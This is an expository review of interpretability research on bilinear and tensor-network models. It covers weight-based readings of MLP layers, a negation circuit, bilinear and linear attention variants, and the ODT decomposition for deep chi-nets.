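### Word pairs in a one-layer language model

A one-layer transformer can be read much like an image classifier, because its unembedding matrix has a direction for every word it can predict. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained one with about 22 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They left out biases and normalisation so that the attention pattern was the only part of the computation they could not read from fixed weights.

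Suppose the current token has embedding e, and we want its effect on the score of some next token c, leaving aside anything attention brings in. If u is the unembedding vector for c, and Q is the interaction matrix for the output direction u, the effect is

u·e + eᵀQe

The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and the second is the MLP layer's contribution. Calculating the sum for every pair of tokens gives a table of which words the model predicts will follow each word. For "girl", the largest entries included "named", "who" and "nodded" as following words, and "little", "young" and "small" as preceding words. The MLP layer mattered most for ambiguous tokens such as "pre", which can begin "precisely", "prepare" or "prefer". Some large entries made no sense, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that these may be noise or a result of representing too many pairs with a matrix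 of limited rank.

The same method works for patterns that involve an earlier token. In this dataset quotation marks appear only around speech, so Pearce and colleagues looked for the pairs of tokens that most strongly predict a quotation mark. In one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon. These weights affect the prediction only when the head attends to the verb.

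Pearce and colleagues then looked at eigenvectors for the word "swim". These mostly reflected grammar that would suit any verb, so they subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs. One of the resulting positive eigenvectors responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths. The most important positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which can precede any verb, and to putting on clothes, which makes sense because "swim" is the beginning of "swimsuit". Although they computed the eigenvectors from the weights, they had to look at the texts that activated each one most to find its meaning, because a direction in a language model can't be displayed as an image.

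An artificial language lets researchers compare such readings with known rules. In the language from the project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, "sees" follows "alice" 70% of the time and "helps" follows it 20% of the time, and these statistics are visible in the product of the embedding and unembedding weights. The language also has four rules that link a word to one several places earlier. Two of them appear as positive entries in the attention weights, and the other two appear as negative entries that become positive when multiplied by another negative weight. A reader who looked only for large positive entries would have missed the latter two.

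### A circuit for negation

For deeper models, Pearce and colleagues use SAE features as the input and output directions, as described earlier. They applied this method to a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories.

The circuit that Pearce and colleagues describe in most detail deals with negation. It computes two output features in the fourth layer, which they call not-good and not-bad. Both are active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the scores of positive words like "good" and "safe", and the other raises those of negative words like "bad" and "hurt". The features point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are close to being two ends of a single scale.

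Among the 15 strongest interactions that feed the not-good feature, input features that favour negative words had large positive interactions with input features for negation, but neither kind had much effect alone. This is the AND gate of the worked example in the previous section. If the story so far points towards "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer pushes the prediction towards "good" instead. As expected, an input feature for positive sentiment interacted with negation in the opposite direction.

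The eigenvalues also fit this description. Two stood out from the rest, at 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair that an ideal AND gate would have.

A person can understand the circuit formed by these two eigenvectors, but it only approximates the exact one. Pearce and colleagues used the two eigenvectors to predict how active the feature would be on real text. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations, or 0.76 when they counted only the cases in which the feature was active. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions account for 44% of the variation in the first case and 58% in the second. The remaining eigenvectors account for the rest.

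Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. It shows that such a circuit can exist in a trained bilinear language model and can be found from the weights, but not how common such tidy circuits are. The language experiments also included no test comparable to the altered images. Nobody removed the circuit or changed its weights to see whether the model stopped handling negation.

### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

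Pearce and colleagues also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict the activations of many SAE features. They used the TinyStories model and two larger models, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, which they trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text from FineWeb. They studied a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. These figures count only the tokens on which a feature was active, because correlations for inactive features are generally lower and, according to Pearce and colleagues, mostly reflect noise. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the predictions were usually better for strong activations than for weak ones. The computation behind a feature's strong activations is often simple, so the negation circuit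 is more likely to be typical in that respect. These results do not show that a person could name the eigenvectors, which Pearce and colleagues did not attempt for these models.

The result also depends heavily on the SAE. For one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and repeated the measurement with two eigenvectors.

| Training time of the SAE (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
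|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of the model's performance recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The first two rows, which are common measures of SAE quality, barely change, while the correlation more than triples. The language model's weights are the same in every column, and only the directions chosen for decomposition differ. After a short training run, the features fell into two groups, one that two eigenvectors predicted well and one that they predicted badly. With longer training, features moved from the badly predicted group to the well predicted one.

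Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a transition near the end of training that the usual measures don't detect. This is plausible, and would mean that a well-trained SAE finds directions that the layer computes in a simple way. But the correlation was still rising at the last doubling, so its final value is unknown, and a researcher with an undertrained SAE could conclude that the same language model's computations were too complicated to understand.

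### Where data enter the reading

In all these experiments, the eigendecomposition uses only the weights. Researchers may still use data to choose an output direction, interpret an eigenvector or check the result.

| Experiment | Source of the output direction | Source of the meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | Weights | Picture made from the weights | Accuracy on test images |
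| Hidden labelling rule | Weights | Picture made from the weights | Comparison with the known rule |
| "Swim" in the one-layer model | Weights | Texts that activate the eigenvector | None beyond those texts |
| Negation circuit | SAE trained on activations | Texts that activate the SAE features | Correlation on text |
| Features of the FineWeb models | SAE trained on activations | None given | Correlation on text |

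The image readings are fully input-independent, and the checks in the last column only test them. The word-pair tables of the one-layer model are also fully input-independent, because both the directions and the token names come from the model itself. The negation circuit is only partly input-independent. The layer multiplies one direction by another with a strength fixed by the weights, whatever the input. But the labels "negation" and "negative sentiment" were inferred from the texts that activated those directions, and might not hold for a different kind of text.

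*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a related criticism of circuit research, including the work on bilinear MLPs. Researchers usually start with a behaviour and look for the weights responsible, which works well when they know what behaviour to look for but doesn't explain everything the model contains. This criticism applies more to the negation circuit than to the image classifiers, where Pearce and colleagues decomposed every class. For a language model with tens of thousands of features, a computer could easily decompose every direction, but people would still have to interpret the results.

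There are also few models to practise on. As Tarasov and colleagues point out, deployed language models still use gated layers with a nonlinearity, so a researcher who wants a bilinear model normally has to train one from scratch. (Pearce and colleagues did manage to fine-tune one existing model into a bilinear one.)

### An agent that looks for cheese

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error. They replaced the nonlinear layers of IMPALA, an existing design for game-playing agents, with bilinear ones, and called the result Bimpala. In the game they studied most closely, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze.

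Many of the agent's layers are convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. A bilinear convolution multiplies the outputs of two filters, so it also has interaction matrices, and their eigenvectors are small filters. Oozeer and colleagues chose an output direction by training a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise from the agent's activations whether there was cheese at a particular position. They used 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They then decomposed the preceding layer along the probe's main direction. The top positive filter responded to many things but most strongly to the cheese, and the top negative filter reduced the response to everything else, so together they worked as a cheese detector.

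The agent's actions provide directions that don't need a probe. For the final layer, Oozeer and colleagues kept one eigenvector per action and deleted all the others, and the agent still solved nearly every maze. Many of the deleted eigenvectors had sizeable eigenvalues, which suggests that the size of an eigenvalue can be a poor guide to whether the agent needs the corresponding eigenvector.

The experiments on the convolution layers are less informative. Keeping two filters for each output channel preserved the agent's full performance, but this removed nothing, because each channel is a product of two filters and therefore has only two nonzero eigenvalues. Deleting the entire last convolution layer only made the agent slower, so the agent did not need that layer to solve the maze.

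Oozeer and colleagues report "significant challenges" in reading the agent's weights without data. Looking at the images that most activated an eigenvector usually did not help either. They had more success when they started with a concept, such as cheese, and used the weights to find out how the network computed it.

### Readable autoencoders for ordinary models

Other work leaves the language model unchanged and makes the SAE bilinear. An ordinary SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts seem to occupy a curve or surface in activation space. The years of a century, for example, might lie along an arc. A bilinear autoencoder represents each feature as a quadratic function of the activations, with its own interaction matrix. The eigenvectors of that matrix span the subspace the concept occupies.

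In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained several bilinear autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. They used the autoencoder's weights to find groups of features that interact, combined the features in each group, and took the three leading eigenvectors of the result as the axes of a plot. They used text only after this step, to plot the activations that the group responded to most strongly. The first digits of years formed a circle, and uses of the word "new" formed a triangle. They inspected about 50 candidates and published the most interesting ones, but report that roughly half showed some structure beyond simple directions.

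The weights also allow an exact comparison between two autoencoders, without any test inputs. Dooms and Gauderis found that autoencoders of the simplest kind were more than 99% similar when they differed only in their random starting point. That figure is for whole autoencoders, and individual features are much less stable. In the 2026 follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, which used the newer Qwen 3.5, autoencoders trained with similar pressure towards sparsity agreed by more than 90% overall, but their individual features agreed by only 15% to 50%. A researcher who named the features of one autoencoder would therefore have to start again with another.

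In the follow-up, as with the SAEs of different ages, the simplicity of features depended partly on how the researchers trained the autoencoder. When training forced each feature to combine only a few directions, five dimensions were enough to describe most features. Without that constraint, nearly every feature spread over many dimensions, and the autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately.

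These autoencoders make a description of the activations readable, but the language model's own layers remain as hard to read as before. The autoencoder's weights determine the exact shape of a feature, but those weights were learned from a sample of text. The researchers have left testing whether changing a feature changes what the language model does to future work.

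## Can attention be made readable in the same way?

A transformer with bilinear MLP layers still has softmax attention, which determines what those layers receive from earlier positions. In the previous section's one-layer language model, for example, the fixed weights did not show when a head would attend to a verb of speaking. To describe a whole transformer by its weights, researchers also have to replace the softmax.

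### What softmax attention already offers

Part of an attention head is readable as it stands. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position i by a query matrix W_Q, and the residual stream at an earlier position j by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the two results is the score:

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M = W_QᵀW_K

M works like the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, but it pairs coordinates of the current token with coordinates of an earlier token.

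In an MLP layer, both factors are the same vector, so only the symmetric part of the matrix matters. Here the two vectors come from different positions, and the antisymmetric part matters too. It allows a head to look from verbs back to nouns without also looking from nouns back to verbs. A reader would therefore use a singular value decomposition instead of eigenvectors:

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ σₘ(uₘ·xᵢ)(vₘ·xⱼ)

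Each term pairs a direction in the current token with a direction in the earlier one. There are at most h terms, where h is the head size, or the length of the query and key vectors, and is often 64 or 128.

The softmax then takes the exponential of every score and divides each result by the total. Both steps make attention harder to read from its weights. Ackermann, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *HOLA*, a paper on faster attention, that the exponential is an infinite sum, 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, with terms of every degree. The degree of a term is the number of input factors it multiplies together. No finite table of weights can describe such a function exactly. The division, as explained earlier, makes each position's share depend on all the other scores.

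### Linear attention and its many variants

Linear attention began as a way to save computation. In 2020, Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential of the score with φ(q)·φ(k), where q and k are the query and key vectors and φ is a fixed function called a feature map. The method is called linear because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to the square of the length.

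This original version is not a polynomial. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), the usual feature map is elu(x) + 1, which equals x + 1 for positive numbers and eˣ for negative ones. It keeps every attention weight positive so the layer can still divide by their sum, which makes the output a ratio.

Removing both the feature map and the division leaves plain linear attention:

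outputᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀMxⱼ) W_OV xⱼ

The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head copies. Every term contains xᵢ once and xⱼ twice, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 3. If an earlier token has a score of 2, its weight is 2, regardless of the other tokens in the text.

*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) notes that many modern variants of linear attention omit the division, which brings them closer to this form. Other changes take recent designs further from it. They address a weakness of plain linear attention, which adds the information from every token into a memory of fixed size, where the entries interfere with one another. The overview *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes remedies that forget or edit old entries, from a single decay gate to separate gates for erasing and writing.

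A fixed decay, which shrinks each attention weight by a constant factor for every step of distance, leaves the model's weights readable because the factors are the same for every text. A gate that depends on the tokens makes the weights harder to read. Designers usually compute such a gate with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid is not a polynomial. Even without a sigmoid, a token's attention weight would include the product of all the gates since that token, so the polynomial's degree would rise with distance.

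The delta rule, another common remedy, has a similar effect. Before it writes a new value into the memory, it subtracts what the memory already holds for the same key. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, gives the update as

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where W is the memory, v is the value to store, I is the identity matrix and β is a step size. If β is constant, every quantity in this formula is still a polynomial in the input. But each new token multiplies the old memory by two more factors of k. After t tokens the memory has degree 2t and the output has degree 2t + 1, so a text of 512 tokens gives a polynomial of degree 1,025. In theory, the weights still describe the function without any data, but a reader would face a different and larger polynomial for each length of text.

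Other designs move the softmax instead of removing it. *STILL* (2026), which converts existing language models to linear attention, adds a gate and uses a feature map that contains two softmaxes.

| Ingredient | Is the layer still a polynomial in its input? |
|---|---|
| Plain dot product, no division | Yes, of degree 3 |
| Feature map containing an exponential | No |
| Division by the sum of the weights | No |
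| Fixed decay with distance | Yes, of degree 3 |
| Sigmoid gate computed from the tokens | No |
| Delta rule with a constant step size | Yes, but the degree grows with the text |

A model with "linear attention" in its name therefore doesn't necessarily have readable weights. Most of these designs were meant to match the accuracy of softmax attention with less computation, and the components that improve accuracy tend to be the ones that stop the layer from being a polynomial.

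### Multiplying patterns

An attention pattern is the table of weights that each position gives to itself and to every earlier position. Plain linear attention produces rather flat patterns. If two tokens have scores of 8 and 4, linear attention gives the first twice the weight of the second, while softmax attention gives it about 55 times the weight.

Squaring each score makes the pattern sharper, with a ratio of 4 to 1 in this example, and the result is still a polynomial. Gelada, Buckman and colleagues (2025) studied this design in *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention*. They call it power attention, and it replaces the exponential with any chosen power of the score. They wanted to train models efficiently on long texts. Their models divide by the sum of the weights and use learned gates, so they are not polynomials even though the squared scores are.

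Squaring an attention score removes its sign, so scores of 3 and −3 both give a weight of 9. A head therefore gives a strong mismatch the same weight as an equally strong match, and it can't subtract anything through a negative weight.

Bilinear attention multiplies two different patterns, element by element. The head has two sets of query and key matrices, trained separately, and therefore two score matrices M₁ and M₂:

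outputᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢᵀM₁xⱼ)(xᵢᵀM₂xⱼ) W_OV xⱼ

In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) describes squared attention as the special case of bilinear attention in which the two sets of weights are the same. He trained language models of about 500 million parameters with bilinear attention and reports only a small loss of performance.

In bilinear attention, each attention weight is the product of two scores, ss′. As in a bilinear MLP layer, this product can be written as a difference of two squares. A bilinear attention pattern is therefore the difference of two patterns whose weights are squared scores, so its own weights can be negative.

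When neither score is negative, the product works like an AND gate. But two negative scores also give a positive product, as in the worked example for the MLP layer, so a token that matches neither rule can get as much weight as one that matches both. Even if the rules in M₁ and M₂ looked sensible, a reader would still have to check whether the model ever produces two negative scores together. Ackermann and colleagues, whose layer also multiplies separately learned patterns, avoid this problem by using feature maps that are never negative, so a token gets a high weight only if both patterns give it a high score. But those maps are not linear, and the layer also divides by the total, so it is not a polynomial either.

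### What the weight tensor contains

Each term of bilinear attention contains the current token's vector twice and the earlier token's vector three times, twice for matching and once for copying. As Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note, this makes the layer a polynomial of degree 5. One tensor describes it exactly, with an index for the output and five for the input. Its entries are products of one entry from each of three matrices:

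T(o; a, b, c, d, e) = M₁(a, c) · M₂(b, d) · W_OV(o, e)

Here o is a coordinate of the output, a and b are coordinates of the current token, and c, d and e are coordinates of the earlier token. Each entry determines how much the product of those five token coordinates adds to o.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small language model with bilinear attention and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The tensor for a single head in this model has 256⁶ entries, or about 281 trillion, which is too many to write out. But the head's actual weights are six small matrices with 49,152 numbers in total. These matrices represent the large tensor as a tensor network, which is a set of small tensors joined along shared indices. Researchers can calculate many properties of the large tensor from the small ones without building it.

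As in the MLP case, different weights can give the same function. Swapping M₁ and M₂ changes nothing, and neither does swapping the roles of c, d and e, since all three refer to the same earlier token. Suppose a head writes to a single output direction, and its output is large when an earlier token is both a noun and plural. Because of the second symmetry, the weights can represent this as attending to nouns and copying whether they are plural, or as attending to plural words and copying whether they are nouns. These are the same function here, but a softmax would make them different because only the matching part would pass through the exponential. Without a softmax, then, the usual separation between where a head looks and what it copies partly depends on how training happened to arrange the weights.

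The causal mask, which stops a position from using later ones, also fits this description. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) writes it as elementwise multiplication by a fixed triangular matrix of ones and zeros, so the mask sets some coefficients to zero and does not change the degree.

Rotary position encodings tell a head how far apart two tokens are. They rotate the query and the key by angles proportional to their positions, and in the dot product the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The matrix M becomes

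M(i − j) = W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K

where R is a rotation that is the same for every text. A reader has a separate score matrix for each distance, which makes 512 of them for a model that reads 512 tokens at a time, but all are products of fixed matrices.

Normalisation fits this approach less well. There is a strong practical reason to control the size of the vectors: without biases, doubling every vector in the sequence multiplies the output of bilinear attention by 2⁵, or 32, compared with 4 for a bilinear MLP layer. Riggs normalises the queries and keys in his 500-million-parameter models, and he acknowledges that this small part of the model is not a tensor network. The effect on readability is limited because normalising a vector's length multiplies each score by a positive number. The fixed matrices therefore still determine the sign of the weight for a given pair of tokens, but no longer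 determine its size.

### Reordering the calculation

Computing an attention pattern directly for a text of n tokens takes work proportional to n²h, because it requires comparing every position with every earlier one. Without a softmax, one can reorder the multiplications to avoid this.

Take a head of size 2, with queries (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) at the current position and keys (c₁, c₂) and (d₁, d₂) at an earlier one. The weight is

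(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂)(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂) = (a₁b₁)(c₁d₁) + (a₁b₂)(c₁d₂) + (a₂b₁)(c₂d₁) + (a₂b₂)(c₂d₂)

In each term on the right, the first bracket depends only on the current token and the second only on the earlier one. The weight is therefore a single dot product between two longer vectors, one containing all products of the two queries' entries and the other all products of the two keys' entries. For head size h, these vectors have h² entries. If we call them q̃ᵢ and k̃ⱼ, and the value vector vⱼ, then the head's output before the final matrix is

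Σⱼ (q̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ)vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼk̃ⱼᵀ) q̃ᵢ

The sum in brackets on the right does not depend on the current query, so the layer can keep it as a running total. At each position, the layer adds one new term and multiplies the total by q̃ᵢ. The total is a table of h × h² numbers, so each step takes work proportional to h³, and a text of n positions takes work proportional to nh³. Softmax attention does not allow this shortcut, because the exponential of a dot product cannot be written as a finite sum of products of a function of the query and a function of the key.

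The reordered calculation takes less computation when n is greater than h², because nh³ is then smaller than n²h. For a head size of 128, the break-even length is 128² = 16,384 tokens. Riggs gives this figure correctly in his formula, as 1.6 × 10⁴, but in the next sentence he writes that bilinear attention is more efficient above 1,600 tokens, which is too low by a factor of ten. The figure of 16,384 is itself a rough guide, since a causal model needs only half of the n² comparisons, which roughly doubles the break-even length.

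Speed also depends on the software. Storing the running total at every position takes too much memory, so Gelada and colleagues store it only at intervals and use ordinary attention in between. With a program written for graphics processors, their squared attention ran 8.6 times faster than a highly optimised version of softmax attention on texts of about 64,000 tokens. Riggs did not write such a program for bilinear attention.

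### The limit on rank

The reordering also shows a limit on the patterns the layer can produce. Before masking, the whole pattern is the product of a matrix with h² columns and a matrix with h² rows, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most h². For example, a pattern in which each of n tokens attends only to itself has rank n. Softmax attention can produce patterns of any rank up to n.

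Ackermann and colleagues show that squared attention has a lower maximum rank than bilinear attention. If both queries are the same, the vector q̃ contains each product of two different entries twice, as with q₁q₂ and q₂q₁, so it has only h(h + 1)/2 distinct values. They also trained single heads on sequences of 512 tokens to test whether these limits matter in practice. Heads with separate queries reached the full rank of h², while those with shared queries stopped at or just below h(h + 1)/2.

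| Attention | Weight on position j | Degree | Highest rank for h = 128 | Work for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Exponential of s, divided by the total | None | n | n²h |
| Plain linear | s | 3 | 128 | nh² |
| Squared | s² | 5 | 8,256 | nh³ |
| Bilinear | ss′ | 5 | 16,384 | nh³ |

For bilinear attention, the rank limit equals the break-even length. On texts short enough that the direct calculation takes less computation, the rank limit therefore has no effect. The small model trained by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has a head size of 32 and processes 512 tokens at a time, well below its limit of 1,024.

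At these lengths, flatter patterns are a more serious problem. *Not All Attention Is Equal* warns that patterns less concentrated than softmax ones can hurt performance on tasks such as copying and retrieval, which require a head to select exactly the right token. Flat patterns are also harder to read. When a softmax head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a reader can describe the pattern fairly well by naming that token, but a head that gives moderate weight to hundreds of tokens has no such short description.

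### What researchers have read so far

The algebra for bilinear attention is as complete as it is for bilinear MLP layers, but there are far fewer examples of researchers reading the weights. The clearest is the artificial language described in the previous section, where rules linking a word to an earlier one were visible in the attention weights of a small tensor-transformer, though the researchers had written those rules themselves.

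For natural language, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the weights of their two-layer model to measure how much its function changed during training. The measurement uses no text and shows sharp transitions between stages, but it does not reveal what any head does. They acknowledge that their experiments show how to detect changes more thoroughly than how to identify the components responsible. Riggs reports the training results of his larger models and leaves interpreting them to future work. Neither project identifies what a bilinear attention head looks for and checks the answer on real text, which would be the counterpart to the negation circuit.

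### A tensor that changes with every input

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) also uses a tensor, but for a very different kind of description. It represents an entire ordinary transformer, including softmax and normalisation, as a single tensor with four indices. For a given text, the tensor's entries give how much each coordinate of each input token contributes to each coordinate of each output position.

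They obtain it by running the model on the text and treating everything that depends on the input as a constant. The attention pattern becomes a fixed matrix, normalisation becomes division by a number already computed, and each neuron's nonlinear function becomes multiplication by the ratio of its output to its input. This ratio is the mask that Sharkey identified as the obstacle to reading an ordinary MLP layer. With these values fixed, every layer is linear, so one can multiply the layers together.

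The resulting tensor reproduces the model's output on that text exactly, but it changes with the text, so it is not an input-independent reading. It is also large, with about 9.7 billion entries for a 128-token text in BERT-Base, an older language model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. The memory required limited Atad and colleagues to models of up to a billion parameters.

The method works well for explaining single predictions. Atad and colleagues used the tensor to rank the tokens of a text by importance, then masked the most important ones and measured how far the model's final representation moved. On BERT, masking in this order moved the representation much further than masking in the order given by earlier methods. The results were less clear for models that predict the next token. They also averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between a profession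 and its usual workplace, and used the average to predict the model's answers for new examples. This worked better than an earlier linear method for most relations, which suggests that the tensor for one text carries over to similar texts.

It is harder to guarantee how well the tensor for one text applies to another. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error from applying the tensor for a text X to a slightly different text X + ε. The bound is the size of the tensor times the size of the change, plus the amount by which the model's output differs between the two texts. The second term is small when the model behaves similarly on both. If the change introduces a backdoor trigger, the model's output changes sharply, and the bound allows an equally large error.

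## Does the reading survive when layers are stacked?

Most networks stack several layers, each working on the output of the one below. The first bilinear layer computes products of two inputs. The second multiplies pairs of those products, so its terms contain up to four inputs, and a stack of L layers has degree 2ᴸ. The number of coefficients grows much faster than the degree:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Coefficients for each output, with 256 inputs |
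|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33,153 |
| 2 | 4 | 186 million |
| 3 | 8 | 526 trillion |
| 12 | 4,096 | A number with more than 400 digits |

The polynomial's degree grows faster in a transformer than in a stack of bilinear MLP layers. Bilinear attention has degree 5 and a bilinear MLP layer has degree 2, so a block containing both multiplies the degree by 10. Twelve blocks, the depth of the smallest GPT-2 model, give a degree of 10¹², so a single term can multiply a trillion numbers together. The weights still determine every coefficient, but the polynomial is too large to write out.

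One response is to keep only the low-degree terms. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* does this for ordinary MLPs and reports that linear and quadratic approximations are tractable on high-dimensional data. These approximations were often enough to interpret simple digit classifiers, but they leave out any interaction among three or more inputs.

### An attempt to expand language models term by term

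Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to go further in 2022 but never published most of the work, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt wanted to know how small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether the next word is "is" or "was". He rewrote the models as sums of terms. The first-order terms gave the effect of individual words on the prediction, the second-order terms the effect of pairs, and so on. The method worked better on custom polynomial models than on the usual architecture, because the polynomial models were easier to decompose.

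By the fifth order, the expressions were so large that they were difficult to compute with reasonable computing resources. The lower orders were computable but hard to understand. Greenblatt found many small heuristics, such as attending more to a word with a capital letter, along with corrections that subtracted part of another term's effect. He saw no simple way to write them all down, and no way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. He now thinks this kind of expansion is probably the wrong strategy because it does not match how models work.

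This is a recollection of unpublished work on small models, so it is weak evidence about other methods. But the computational problem is general. In a comment on *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs agrees that the same approach would fail on tensor-transformers because the number of terms grows exponentially.

### Leaving the polynomial folded up

We can often learn something about a polynomial without expanding it. The expression (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₅₆)⁸ fits on one line, but multiplying it out gives about 510 trillion terms. We can still find the sum of its coefficients by setting every input to 1, which gives 256⁸.

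A stack of bilinear layers has a similar compact form. Each layer multiplies two copies of the output of the layer below, so the number of copies doubles at each step down to the input. A three-layer network drawn in full is a tree with one copy of the third layer's tensor, two of the second's, four of the first's and eight of the embedding matrix. All copies of a layer are identical, so the computer stores each tensor only once. Memory therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the degree of the polynomial the network computes doubles with each one.

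The tree is a tensor network, and some properties of the large tensor it represents can be calculated one layer at a time. Researchers have used this to find which directions inside a network matter most to its output and to measure how similar two networks are.

### Ranking directions by their effect on the whole network

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) introduced the χ-net, a stack of L bilinear layers between an embedding and an unembedding matrix. Each layer also receives a constant input of 1. Without it, every term in the network's output would have degree exactly 2ᴸ, and the network could not represent the lower-degree relationships that most real problems involve.

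An SVD of a single layer shows which directions carry the most weight, but in a deep network this can be misleading because later layers may not use those directions. Suppose the first layer computes 10x₁² and x₂², and the second layer uses only x₂². An SVD of the first layer would rank x₁² highest because of its large weight, even though x₁² has no effect on the output.

Dooms and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called ODT, for orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

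Orthogonalisation starts at the input. It splits each layer's weights into a tensor, whose outputs have length one and are at right angles to one another, and a remainder. It then multiplies the remainder into the layer above. The network still computes the same function, but all differences in scale have moved up to the unembedding matrix, so a direction can no longer appear important just because an early layer uses large numbers.

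Diagonalisation works back from the output. At each connection between layers, it calculates a Gram matrix, which measures how much the whole network's tensor depends on each direction passing through that connection. Its eigenvectors are the new directions, and its eigenvalues rank them. In the example above, x₁² would get an eigenvalue of zero. Since all copies of a layer are identical, the algorithm needs only one Gram matrix per layer, however many times the layer appears in the tree.

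Truncation deletes the lowest-ranked directions. Dooms and colleagues prove that the tensor of the whole network changes by at most a fraction ε of its size if each Gram matrix loses no more than ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of its squared size, where L is the number of layers. To keep the error within 10% in a three-layer network, each matrix can lose about 0.07%. With twelve layers the limit falls to about 0.0001%, because an error in a shared tensor appears in every copy. This guarantee applies to the weight tensor, and Dooms and colleagues leave a similar bound on the loss to future work.

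The running time is proportional to the depth and to the fourth power of the layer width h. Memory is the tighter limit, since the algorithm has to store about h³ numbers, which is 17 million for a width of 256 and 69 billion for a width of 4,096.

CompInterp, an online book by the researchers behind the χ-net, explains that a feature's effect on later layers can be calculated exactly from a χ-net's weights. In an ordinary network, researchers have to remove the feature and watch what happens to learn its effect.

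### A three-layer digit classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that is harder than MNIST. Their network had three bilinear layers of width 256 and correctly labelled about 85% of the test images. They could remove about 70% of its dimensions without loss of accuracy and about 90% with a small loss.

They also compared ODT with an SVD of each layer by itself. The table gives the effective dimension of each connection, roughly the number of directions that carry significant weight.

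| Connection | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the layers looks simple by itself, but the network as a whole uses few directions. ODT's effective dimension is very low at the first two connections, partly because the constant input dominates the count there. When Dooms and colleagues left that input out, the effective dimension was about 14 at every connection.

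Products with the constant made up about 90% of the first two layers' weights, measured by overall size. Multiplying a feature by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly add up simple patterns, such as edges and rough digit shapes. Most of the multiplication of features by each other happens in the third layer.

For each digit, Dooms and colleagues took the leading eigenvector of the third layer and traced it back to the pixels as though the first two layers were linear. This produced clearly recognisable digits. The next eigenvector usually showed the digit's most distinctive stroke, and those with negative eigenvalues showed strokes that would turn it into another digit. For example, a stroke closing the top counted against a 5 because it would make the image look like a 9. The pictures are approximate because the tracing ignores the nonlinear part of the early layers,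 although the decomposition they come from is exact before truncation.

The same features helped explain why the network recognised one 3 that looked like a 9. A feature for 9 made the largest positive contribution, but many small negative contributions together outweighed it, so 3 scored slightly higher. A list of the few strongest features would have suggested a 9.

The experiment is a weaker test of depth than the number of layers suggests. On the same task, a χ-net with one bilinear layer reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for three layers and 23% for a linear model, so one round of multiplication was enough for most of the task. ODT correctly showed that the network was almost shallow, but it has not yet been tested on a network that needs several layers of multiplication.

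### Measuring whether two networks compute the same function

The tree structure also helps with comparing two networks, which is a more modest goal than explaining one. The obvious methods both have weaknesses. Comparing outputs on a sample of inputs misses any difference the sample doesn't reveal. Comparing weight matrices entry by entry can find differences that don't matter, since reordering a layer's neurons changes the matrices but not the function.

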